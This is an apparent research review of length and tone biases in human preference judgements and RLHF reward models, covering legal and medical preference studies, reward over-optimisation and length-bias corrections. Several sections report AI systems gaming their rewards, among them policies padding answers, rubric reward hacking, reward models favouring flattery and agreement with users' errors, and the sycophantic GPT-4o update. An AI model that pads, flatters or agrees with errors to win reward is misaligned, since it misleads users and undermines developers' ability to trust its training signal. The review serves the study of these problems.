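| Comparison | Number of judgements | Chose excellent when it was longer | Chose excellent when it was shorter |
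|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |

Length, or something that comes with it, clearly affects these choices. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 66% of the excellent answers' original advantage over an even split is associated with length. Their estimate assumes that length helps the longer answer equally before and after the reversal. A peak would violate this assumption, because the reversal in the example keeps the gap at 300 words but raises the pair's average length from 850 words to 1,150.

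The results can be read without this assumption. Let Q be the advantage of the excellent answers apart from length, in percentage points above 50%. Let L₁ be the advantage of being longer in the original pairs and L₂ the same advantage in the reversed ones. For the 180 comparisons with intermediate answers,

Q + L₁ = 24.4 and Q − L₂ = −7.2

If the excellent answers were at least as good apart from length, Q is not negative and L₂ must be at least 7.2 points, so extra length was still helping in the reversed pairs. If preference had peaked at a length below the midpoints of those pairs, L₂ would have been negative and the lawyers would have chosen the excellent answers more than half the time.

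This evidence against a peak is fairly weak, though. The 95% confidence interval for the drop from 74.4% to 42.8% runs from 14.6 to 46.9 points, much wider than 180 independent judgements would give. Widening the interval around 42.8% by the same factor gives roughly 31% to 55%, which includes an even split. The model also wrote the longer answers from scratch, so they may have contained more useful analysis, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

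The researchers also sorted their original pairs by difference in length. The better answer won 64.0% of the time in the quarter with the smallest gaps, then 67.1%, 70.7% and finally 65.7% in the quarter with the largest gaps, which ran from 962 to 3,171 words. The final drop of 5 points is small enough to be chance, so it is weak evidence of a peak. Even in that last quarter, lawyers chose the better answer, which was almost always the longer one, about two-thirds of the time.

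*PARIKSHA* (2024), a larger and older study, found a similar pattern when native speakers of ten Indian languages compared answers on their phones. They slightly preferred longer answers, and this preference grew with the difference in length but weakened once the gap passed 100 words. The researchers suspected that some of the much longer answers were gibberish, because the models of the time wrote poorly in these languages.

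The preference for longer answers weakened at large gaps but did not reverse, and the gap is the wrong quantity to sort by. A pair of 50 and 200 words has the same gap as a pair of 750 and 900, but the invented reader, whose ideal is 300 words, would choose the longer answer in the first pair and the shorter in the second. The study's 300-word cap makes the pattern even harder to interpret. In a pair with a gap of more than 100 words, the midpoint can't exceed 250, so people with an ideal of 300 words should still prefer the longer answer, and more strongly as the gap grows. The weakening could mean that people wanted much shorter answers on a phone, but poor writing explains it at least as well.

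In the human study in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, 25 technology workers who knew language models well judged GPT-4's answers to 805 instructions. They compared answers it wrote when prompted in different ways with its ordinary answers, which averaged about 364 words. Concise answers beat the ordinary ones 10.8% of the time, and detailed answers did so 61.6% of the time.

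The researchers then replaced the ordinary answers with ones from the same length band as the answer being tested. Concise answers now won 29.6% of comparisons and detailed ones 56.0%. Matching the lengths roughly halved each win rate's distance from 50%, and the rest presumably reflects content or style. Matching made little difference to concise answers from two other models. Their win rate rose from 5.7% to 7.2% for Llama 3 70B and fell from 9.2% to 8.6% for Qwen1.5 72B. GPT-4 wrote all the comparison answers, so these figures also reflect differences in ability between the models.

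These results show that the participants preferred detailed answers to concise ones, but the steps are too few and too coarse to locate a peak. The same paper does report win rates that rise and then fall with length, but with GPT-4 as the judge, not people. Answers averaging 708 words won 71.2% of comparisons with the ordinary ones, and answers averaging 913 words won 67.0%. The paper also describes a simple question, whether a tweet was offensive, on which people chose a shorter answer that GPT-4 rejected. Simple questions plausibly have lower ideal points, but the researchers selected this case as an illustration.

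The largest set of recent choices comes from medicine. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons that more than 736 clinicians made between answers from 13 models. The winning answers were longer than the losing ones. However, nobody varied the length, and different models answered different mixes of questions.

This evidence could mean that people want a moderate length that is longer than most of the answers they saw, or that they prefer longer answers throughout that range and well beyond it. The two explanations predict different choices only for pairs of equally good answers whose average length is high, and none of these studies reports results for such pairs separately.

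The second reading describes the choices better so far. People preferred longer answers overall in the legal, Indian and medical studies. Where that preference weakened at large gaps in length, it never clearly became a preference for shorter answers. This is evidence against an ideal point low in the tested ranges, but little evidence for or against one near the top of them or above. The lawyers' data are public, so other researchers could check whether the preference falls, but quality and length are so closely correlated in the original comparisons that only the 300 reversed ones would help much.

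### Quick ratings and the experience of using an answer

Choosing between two answers on a screen is also a poor substitute for having to use one of them. In Yang and colleagues' study, the median comparison took 1.92 minutes. Each lawyer compared three answers to a task in all three pairings, so a full set took about six minutes, long enough to read roughly 1,400 words at a typical 240 words a minute. The excellent answers were usually about twice as long as the intermediate ones. When the difference was 600 words, which was common in this study, those two answers alone would contain about 1,800 words, so many of the lawyers probably skimmed.

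Evaluators who skim would miss the burden of reading a long answer, and Yang and colleagues suggest that quick judgements may partly reflect rules of thumb such as favouring length. But in their data, the better answer won 64.9% of the faster evaluations and 70.8% of the slower ones. That answer was nearly always longer, so lawyers who took more time seem to have chosen the longer answer slightly more often. This comparison can't settle the matter either, because the researchers didn't assign the time and long answers take longer to read.

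Experience made a larger difference. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the better, and usually longer, answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with at least 20 years, though there were only seven lawyers in the senior group. Senior lawyers may have less patience for long documents, or may have disagreed about which answers were better.

Elhassan and colleagues found a different gap between how clinicians chose answers and how they rated them. When clinicians had scored both answers, they rated the one they chose no more accurate than the other in 39% of cases and no safer in 46%. Most of these were ties, since they rated their choice less accurate in only 2.1% of cases and less safe in 4.0%. A model using length and the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness predicted their choices slightly better than one using their ratings of accuracy and safety.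 Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness surface features, but completeness is part of the substance of a medical answer, and the analysis doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Those safety scores are still ratings and don't record what happened when someone relied on an answer. Studies of people using answers hint more strongly at a decline past a certain length. In the tutoring study described earlier, longer replies were associated with less understanding. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* found that people judged wrong answers most accurately when the answers were of medium length. Neither study measured how much people liked the answers, so it is quite possible that people choose the longer answer at a glance but do better with the shorter one.

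In an experiment, researchers could assign some people to choose between versions of an answer after looking at them for a minute, and others to choose after using both versions on similar tasks, such as filling in a form or explaining a decision to a colleague. If the second group has a lower ideal point for length, quick ratings overstate the length people want. If both groups keep choosing the longest version, the burden of reading is smaller than in the invented curve, at least up to that length.

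### Detail, formality and enthusiasm

There is much less evidence for attributes other than length, though detail has more than the rest. *Explaining Length Bias* deliberately varied detail by comparing concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and people preferred more detail. But the more detailed answers were also longer, and matching answers by length leaves too few levels of detail to test whether preference falls beyond some point. Yang and colleagues changed analytical depth, completeness and nuance together, so their results can't identify the best amount of any one of them. A direct test would compare several levels of detail at equal length, replacing repetition and general remarks with specifics.

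No published experiment appears to vary the formality or enthusiasm of an AI answer over several steps and measure how much people like each version. *PARIKSHA* comes closest on formality. After reading some of the judgements, the researchers remarked that people tended to prefer friendly, well-formatted answers with colloquial language and examples. They didn't vary these features separately, and a preference for colloquial answers over stiff ones doesn't show whether people would dislike slang.

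The warmth experiment in *Personalized to Persuade*, described earlier, compared warm answers with neutral ones. Two levels of warmth can show which one people prefer, but they can't show a peak, because a straight line fits any two points. Detecting a peak takes at least three levels, and five would give some idea of where preference starts to fall.

Tone also has no natural unit, whereas length can be counted in words. Researchers would first need one group of raters to place each version on a scale from cold to gushing. A different group would then say how much they liked each version and whether its enthusiasm was too little, too much or about right. The versions would have to match in length and content and cover several situations, since someone asking about a bereavement presumably wants a different tone from someone planning a birthday party.

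## What trained reward models do as answers get longer or warmer

Researchers can test a reward model far more thoroughly than they can test readers. It gives the same answer the same score every time, and scoring thousands of versions takes little compute. Even so, most studies have tested whether reward rises with an attribute, and few have tested for the amount at which it stops rising.

### How much of the reward gain comes from length

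In 2023 Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to open questions. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange, with preferences inferred from users' upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one under instructions meant to make it worse. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with each reward model, and the policies' answers got longer in all three settings.

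To see how much length mattered, they sorted the answers into 20-token length bands and compared the average reward before and after training within each band, so that a shift to longer answers couldn't explain a gain. They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
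| Average length after training | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Stack's share was probably high because its answers started close to the length limit and had little room to grow. On WebGPT, the lengths before and after training barely overlapped, so few length bands allowed a real comparison. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15.1%. The method also counts any useful content that came with the extra words as an effect of length.

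The length-only reward didn't simply pay for every extra token. For an answer of x tokens it was

1 − |x/L − 1|

where L is a target length. This rises in a straight line to L and falls beyond it, so it has an ideal point. The researchers set L at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, values that let answers grow without becoming too long. On WebGPT, training also cut answers off at 156 tokens, so the policy never reached the side where the reward falls.

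The learned rewards therefore added little to a sensible target length, at least as judged by the language models that simulated human annotators. Longer answers did not always win, though. When the researchers removed the KL penalty on RLCD and kept the length-only reward, the average answer grew from 98 tokens to 163 and the win rate fell from 64% to 51%. The drop could mean that the answers had passed an ideal length, but Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty had been preventing repetitive text, so the answers may have become worse as well as longer. Training on length must also have changed something else about the answers, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 117 tokens and a win rate of only 52%.

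The reward models also favoured longer answers more clearly than their data did. The longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD, yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. These percentages and correlations aren't directly comparable, because even a weak preference for length produces a high correlation if a model has learned little else. Singhal and colleagues think this happened here. The models learned almost nothing from most examples, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer.

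Whether reward rises or falls with length depends on what the annotators judge. The scores of a reward model trained on judgements of harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, perhaps because refusals are short.

### A curve fitted to the reward

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* introduces FiMi-RM, which estimates the whole curve of reward against answer length. The curve can show where reward levels off, which a correlation can't. The method first trains an ordinary reward model on 30,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dialogue dataset and leaves its length bias in place. It then trains a second network, with about 6,400 parameters, whose only input is the number of tokens in an answer. This network converts that number into 32 sine and cosine values, passes them through two small blocks of layers and outputs a predicted reward. It is trained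 so that its predictions correlate as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores.

The function of length that correlates best with the scores is the average score at each length, m(x), or any shifted or rescaled copy of it. The fitted curve therefore estimates how the average reward changes with length, though its absolute height and steepness are arbitrary. It rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words), then becomes much flatter and in some cases slopes slightly downwards.

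To correct the bias, the researchers continue training the reward model with a second term added to its Bradley–Terry loss. This term is the absolute correlation between the model's scores and the fitted curve, so training now favors a small correlation. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps to keep the curve up to date as the scores change.

If the small network fits perfectly, its curve is m, and the covariance between the scores r and the curve is

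Cov(r, m) = Var(m)

This is zero only if m is the same at every length, so the correction pushes towards a reward whose average doesn't depend on length. It would flatten a real ideal point as readily as a bias, and only the Bradley–Terry term counteracts this. The researchers say it remains an open question whether human preferences are entirely independent of length.

They tested the result on held-out comparisons, in 58% of which people had preferred the longer answer.

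| Accuracy | Ordinary reward model | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, preferred answer longer | 80.7% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, preferred answer shorter | 56.9% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all comparisons | 70.1% | 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, preferred answer longer | 80.9% | 69.1% |
| Gemma2-9B, preferred answer shorter | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, all comparisons | 66.4% | 67.3% |

Before the correction, the Gemma model chose correctly less than half the time when people preferred the shorter answer. Afterwards, it was about equally accurate whether people preferred the shorter or the longer answer.

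Unequal accuracy doesn't prove bias, though. The invented reader with an ideal point of 300 words prefers 200 words to 100 in 84% of choices between answers that are otherwise alike. The most accurate model would predict the longer answer every time, so it would score 100% on pairs where the reader chose the longer answer and 0% on the rest. These accuracies can't reveal a peak either, because the pairs are grouped by whether the reader chose the longer answer, not by the midpoint between the two lengths.

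When the corrected model chose the best of eight answers from a Qwen policy, the win rate over the starting model rose from 68.3% to 72.6%, as judged by GPT-4 with a statistical adjustment for length. The average answer shrank from 148 tokens to 125. Replacing the small network with a straight line still gave a win rate of 71.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on the bend at 100 tokens, which added about one percentage point, possibly by chance. Polynomial regression gave 67.1%, worse than no correction.

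### What the curve can't show

The curve combines answers to different prompts, but their scores are not on a common scale because the Bradley–Terry loss compares only answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives 50-word and 100-word answers to one prompt scores of 1 and 0.5, and gives 400-word and 450-word answers to another prompt scores of 4 and 3.5. The shorter answer scores higher on both prompts, but a curve through all four points rises steeply. Subtracting 3 from both scores for the second prompt would remove the rise without changing any prediction. Singhal and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating correlations within each prompt.

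The curve also mixes length with quality. The researchers didn't vary an answer's length while keeping its content fixed, so the rise up to 100 tokens may partly reflect longer answers that deserved higher scores. The slight decline in some of the curves might reflect a real peak, a few poor long answers or noise. Because the data are mostly short dialogue, the decline doesn't show how reward models would score 900-word answers.

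Even if the flattening is real, it doesn't prevent overshooting. Take the invented annotator who skims, and so values an answer of x words at 10·ln(x), while the reader's true value is 10·ln(x) − x/30. Suppose a reward model learns the annotator's curve, and the policy starts with a mean length of 150 words and a standard deviation of 60. After training, the policy's most likely length satisfies

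x(x − 150) = 36,000/β

which gives 279 words at β = 1, 506 at β = 0.2 and 680 at β = 0.1. The reward gets steadily flatter, yet the policy still goes well past 300 words.

A reward model's scores can also peak too early. If they really did start to fall after about 75 words, whatever the question, strong optimisation would give the invented reader answers about a quarter as long as they should be.

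Newer reward models don't all favour length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184, and a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477. They checked whether each model scored the correct answer above the wrong one, and whether padding changed this. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured the padded answers. Several recent models penalised them, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

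This experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of length than FiMi-RM's curve does, because padding shouldn't change whether an answer is correct. But it scores the correct answer at only two lengths, so it can show whether the reward rises or falls between them but not where it peaks. A model that penalised 477 words might score 250 words above 171, or might score the shortest answer highest. Scoring the same answers at five or six lengths would distinguish these cases, and researchers would need human judges only to compare the reward's peak with the length people prefer.

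### When reward climbs and quality falls

Lambert uses "over-optimisation" for any case in which training improves answers for a while and then makes them worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without human judgements. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the policies' gold scores.

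If d is again the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score closely followed

d(α − β·d) for best-of-n selection

d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Setting the slopes to zero puts the peaks at d = α/(2β) and d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the gold score fell. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given divergence.

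The invented policy trained on a straight-line reward follows the first formula, with α = √2 and β = 0.4, so a reward that leaves out the ideal point can produce this kind of curve.

Random error in the proxy can't by itself make the gold score fall as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues show that if the error is independent of true quality and both are normally distributed, the expected gold score keeps rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. When error and quality have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score raises the expected gold score by half a point.

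Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, and they use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy could learn to favour length even where it no longer helps. This example describes satiation, not necessarily an ideal point. But they add in a footnote that, in other experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred a short one.

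Gao and colleagues didn't test whether length caused the fall in their own runs. The gold score also came from a reward model, which may have had its own length bias. If that model always scored longer answers higher, added length would have raised the gold score, and some other flaw must have lowered it. In that case, the experiment couldn't have detected a length beyond which people like answers less.

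### Telling a missed peak from another flaw

Several studies from 2026 found that quality fell while reward rose when training scored answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do. In a medical test in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the independent score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training reward kept climbing to 72%. We can't tell from the curve alone which attribute, if any, went too far.

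*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778 during training. Longer answers satisfied more of the rubric items that require something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with the items that require something to be absent. Longer answers also contain more claims, each of which might be wrong. This resembles the earlier account of how a peak arises: the benefit of covering more points flattens while the expected number of errors grows, and a reward that counts mostly the benefit continues to favor longer answers. The drawback of length here is errors rather than reading time. The researchers describe these patterns as correlations and don't claim that length caused the errors.

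Overshooting an ideal point explains much less of the failure in *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a model on legal reasoning. Of 320 test questions, 141 went from right to wrong during training and only 4 went from wrong to right. Answers also became 86 words longer and gained citations and legal jargon. Readers may well have an ideal amount of jargon, but exceeding it wouldn't make a correct verdict wrong. The reward failed to track correctness, which people always want more of.

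The way quality changes during training can sometimes rule out overshooting an ideal point as the explanation for a drop. Suppose training makes answers longer and changes nothing else. If quality peaks at a single ideal length, it rises throughout when training stops short of that length, rises and then falls when training passes it, and falls from the start when the answers were already too long. It can't fall and then recover. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can fall and then recover, as well as improve throughout or decline from the start. A policy whose quality fell and then recovered as its answers grew longer would need another explanation, such as a second attribute or a preference with two peaks.

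Researchers could test the cause of a rise followed by a fall more directly by asking people to compare answers of the same length from before and after the turning point. If the fall happened because answers missed the ideal length, matching lengths should remove most of it. If people still prefer the earlier answers, something other than length got worse. Singhal and colleagues make this comparison within length bands for reward, but not for human judgements.

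### Flattery, confidence and tone

Nearly all tests of tone have compared two versions of an answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add flattery, jargon, vagueness, padding or lists. They then rewrote each new version back to the original style and compared the two rewrites, so that both answers carried the marks of rewriting. For each attribute, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

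People chose the flattering version about half the time, and four reward models did so at a similar rate. Three language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that the reward models and people often disagreed about individual pairs, despite their similar overall rates.

An unfolding model predicts an even split between neutral and gushing answers when people's ideal amount of flattery lies halfway between the two. The same split would arise if people didn't care about flattery, or if half liked it and half hated it. A mildly friendly version would distinguish a halfway ideal from indifference, but the study didn't include one.

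The same problem affects jargon. In a sample of training pairs where only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models favoured jargon much more often than people did, and their choices conflicted with the human majority in over half the test pairs. This is good evidence that the models overvalue jargon, but it doesn't show whether their scores would eventually fall as jargon increased.

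*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studied agreement with a user's mistaken view. For each prompt, the researchers scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This again tests only the direction of the preference. That may be enough for a factual error, since few people would defend even moderate agreement with something false.

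Other reward models are built so that more of a trait either always raises the score or always lowers it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes one that multiplies each rubric score by a fitted coefficient and adds the results. Sycophancy received a positive coefficient, even though the written principles that guided the preferences discourage it. The researchers suggest that developers could constrain the signs of such coefficients. A negative sign would stop the model from rewarding sycophancy, but the score would still change linearly with each trait, so fixing the sign for warmth would favour either the coldest answer or the most effusive one.

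Confidence has been tested most thoroughly. Fein and colleagues added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers and found that all five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with the hedge. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. In a separate test, they attached a confidence rating of low, medium or high to each answer and recorded which rating the reward model preferred. Three levels are enough to show whether reward peaks at "medium", but the researchers measured how the preferred rating correlated with the model's accuracy, not how reward changed across the levels. Their standard also implies that the ideal level of confidence depends on the answer, and should be high when it is right and low when it is wrong.

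None of these experiments varied warmth separately from flattery or agreement. A warm answer can still correct the user, so results on sycophancy don't show how reward changes with warmth.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of tone in a deployed model came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. In its May post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

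According to the post, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Like the hurried annotator's bonus for length, an added reward of this kind can move a peak without removing it. Suppose, in an invented example, that enthusiasm t runs from 0 to 10 and readers like 4 best. The main reward is −w(t − 4)², and user feedback adds u points for each unit of enthusiasm. The total peaks at

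t = 4 + u/(2w)

With w = 0.25 and u = 0.5, the peak is at 5, which few readers would notice. Halving w and doubling u moves it to 8. OpenAI didn't publish the weights or shapes of its rewards, so this is only one way the changes it described could have had such a large effect.

OpenAI's own checks hadn't stopped the release. Most offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The user trial compared the new version with the old one, so it could show only which of the two users preferred at the time. A version with half the change in tone might have beaten both.

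## Length-bias corrections and the preference shape each assumes

Researchers have proposed many ways to stop reward models from favouring longer answers. Each relies on an assumption about how an answer's value changes with length, though papers rarely state it. Some methods subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every word. Others try to make the reward unrelated to length, and a few let the value of extra length depend on the prompt.

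### Subtracting a straight line

The simplest correction replaces the reward r with r − α·L, where L is the length of the answer and α is the charge per word or token. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, built this charge into DPO, which has no separate reward model to correct. The optimal policy under the charge is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − α·L(y)) / β) / Z(x)

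Solving for r adds α·L to the usual DPO reward, so the loss for a pair becomes

−log σ(D + α·(L_chosen − L_rejected))

where D is β log(π/π₀) for the chosen answer minus the same quantity for the rejected one. When the chosen answer is longer, the length term already accounts for part of the choice, so the policy learns less from that pair. It learns more from pairs in which people chose the shorter answer.

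Park and colleagues tested the length penalty on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using human choices between dialogue answers and between summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen answers were barely longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries, but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the penalty, lengths stayed much closer to the starting model's. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with the ones people had preferred. At the same average length, policies trained with the penalty had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than ordinary DPO policies.

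Those comparisons match length by changing both β and α, so they don't isolate the effect of the length penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that at β = 0.05 the penalty lowered the win rate on summaries from about 56% to about 45%. With 256 summaries per setting, a drop of that size is about 2.5 standard errors, so Lamparth and colleagues are probably right to count it as real, although Park and colleagues called their drop on summaries statistically insignificant. Part of the drop may reflect GPT-4's bias toward longer summaries.

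A similar term can go into the training of a reward model. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) adds ρ·L to the score inside the loss, so that the rest of the model can learn to score quality. However, *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that a length penalty and Park and colleagues' method shortened answers only to a limited extent over repeated rounds of DPO.

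The main objection concerns what a straight line does to a reward that was right. Suppose a reward model has learned the invented reader's curve, −(x − 300)²/18,000, exactly. The developers check it for length bias on answers whose lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 150 words. The best-fitting line through the scores rises by 1/60 of a point per word, which looks like a bias towards length. Subtracting it gives

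−(x − 300)²/18,000 − x/60 = −(x − 150)²/18,000 − 3.75

The correction has moved the reward's peak from 300 words to 150. The reader would choose a 300-word answer over a 150-word one 78% of the time, but the corrected reward predicts 22%. With this curve, the correction always moves the peak to the average length of the answers the developers measured. If those answers had averaged 450 words, the peak would have moved to 450.

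If the reward model has instead learned the straight line x/60, subtracting the whole trend leaves no reward for length, and the policy stays at 150 words. A smaller length penalty could bring it to 300. In the earlier invented example of training from 150-word answers, the right penalty is one point per 120 words when β is 0.2 and one point per 80 words when β is 0.1. Developers would have to know the ideal length to calculate either penalty.

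### Making the reward unrelated to length

ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a reward model two output heads. Training pushes the length head to correlate with length and the quality head to be uncorrelated with it. The developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head. Lamparth and colleagues report that this brought the quality head's correlation with length close to zero on held-out comparisons, and that ODIN's policies scored better than ordinary ones at the same length.

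Other teams' attempts to reproduce ODIN went less well. Bu and colleagues (2025) found that its policy won 28% of comparisons with an uncorrected policy and lost 31%, though its answers were shorter. Kim and colleagues (2026) measured a win rate of 12.2% for ODIN and 19.0% for the uncorrected policy. Their ODIN policy also did worse than the model it started from, so that run may have failed.

A reward can have zero correlation with length and still depend on it, because a curve can rise and fall with no overall slope. If the lengths in the data are symmetric around their average, a quadratic reward has zero correlation with length only when it peaks at that average. If answers average 150 words, the condition allows the invented reader's reward to peak at 150 words but not at 300. Requiring zero correlation has the same effect as subtracting the best-fitting line.

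Local calibration, published by Huang and colleagues in 2025, removes the whole curve instead. It estimates m(L), the average reward among answers of about length L, and replaces r with

r − γ·m(L)

where γ is normally 1. The estimate comes from regressions that give the most weight to answers of nearby lengths, so the method needs no retraining. According to Lamparth and colleagues, it raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by an average of 2.9 points across 33 models. Policies trained with DPO on the calibrated rewards had win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher after adjustment for length.

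The method assumes that longer and shorter answers are equally good on average. If answers differ only in length and the reward matches the invented reader's curve, m(L) is that curve. Subtracting it leaves a constant, so every length gets the same reward. FiMi-RM, the curve-fitting method described in the previous section, pushes towards the same flat reward.

Another group of methods treats length as a confounder, something that influences annotators' choices but isn't part of what they want. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) trains a small second model to absorb the effect of length, then discards that model before reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred the resulting policy's answers to those of an uncorrected one 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half, even though the answers were shorter. Kim and colleagues added counterfactual comparisons to the training data to teach the reward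 model how a choice should change when one property of an answer changes. Their policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. But they checked the reward model's length bias only on pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, so a model that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) applies the same idea to tone and format, treating exclamation marks, paragraph breaks and bold text as possible sources of bias alongside length. If the reward did not depend on exclamation marks, an answer would score the same with one as with twenty.

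Ignoring length matters when answers carry the same content. If someone pads the invented reader's 300-word answer to 900 words without adding information, the reader loses 20 points, at one point per 30 words. A reward that doesn't depend on length gives both versions the same score, so it neither encourages nor discourages the policy from padding.

Developers can also balance the data so that the longer answer wins half the time, but this discards evidence as well as bias. When every pair has a midpoint of 150 words, the invented reader nearly always has good reason to choose the longer answer, and balancing would hide that. When Singhal and colleagues tried it on WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward went from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and accuracy still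 dropped by 6.9 points.

### Letting the value of length depend on the prompt

Bu and colleagues designed a method for prompts that call for different lengths. Like ODIN, it has a quality head and a length head, but it keeps both:

r = r_quality + w(prompt) · r_length

The model learns the weight w from the prompt, so extra length can get more credit when the prompt asks for a thorough explanation than when it asks a yes-or-no question. GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy in 37% of comparisons and an uncorrected one in 28%. The average answer shrank from 261 tokens to 228. Lamparth and colleagues note that these results come from a single run without a reported margin of error.

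The research also gave good evidence against treating all prompts alike. Both data balancing and ODIN's approach more than doubled the reward model's error rate on prompts where annotators had favoured the longer answer.

A weight that depends on the prompt can still leave a monotone reward for each prompt. In the earlier invented mixture, half the questions have an ideal length of 100 words and half have 500. Suppose the policy starts with answers averaging 300 words, with a standard deviation of 60. At 300 words, each extra word adds 1/45 of a point on the long questions and subtracts as much on the short ones. If the length head is a straight line, the weight can learn both slopes. At β = 0.4, training then moves the averages to exactly 500 and 100 words. At β = 0.2, the answers to the long questions reach 700 words, and the reward for the short questions keeps rising as the answers shrink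 to zero words. The method learns whether answers should get longer or shorter, but the reward has no peak at which to stop unless the quality head happens to supply one.

Cai and colleagues (2026) address the same problem with response-conditioned modelling, which aims to separate judgements of content from length requirements. Lamparth and colleagues report that it improved on the baseline after reinforcement learning. When a user asks for under 200 words, a reward model can check the response against that limit. Most prompts don't specify a length, so the model has to infer one from people's choices.

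### Is length a spurious cue?

People who want to remove length from the reward can point to the gap between human choices and what models learn from them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses were slightly longer on average, but that length had only a limited influence on its own. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained an ordinary reward model on data it describes as having no explicit preference for length. The model's scores still had a 0.53 correlation with length on RM-Bench, a separate test set. The paper's correction reduced this to 0.47, the lowest of the methods compared, so most of the correlation remained.

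Park and colleagues observed a similar gap within a single policy. The reward implicit in their DPO policies had little or no correlation with length on the training data, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers the policies wrote themselves. Their length penalty also changed the course of training. Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate on dialogue within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. With the penalty, the policy kept improving for two passes and ended with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. This is good evidence that rewarding length had been displacing other improvements.

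The argument for rewarding length depends on what the extra words contain. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* for the finding that rewards rise with length when the additional words carry real information. Bu and colleagues' results on prompts that need longer answers show how a length correction that ignores content can harm a reward model.

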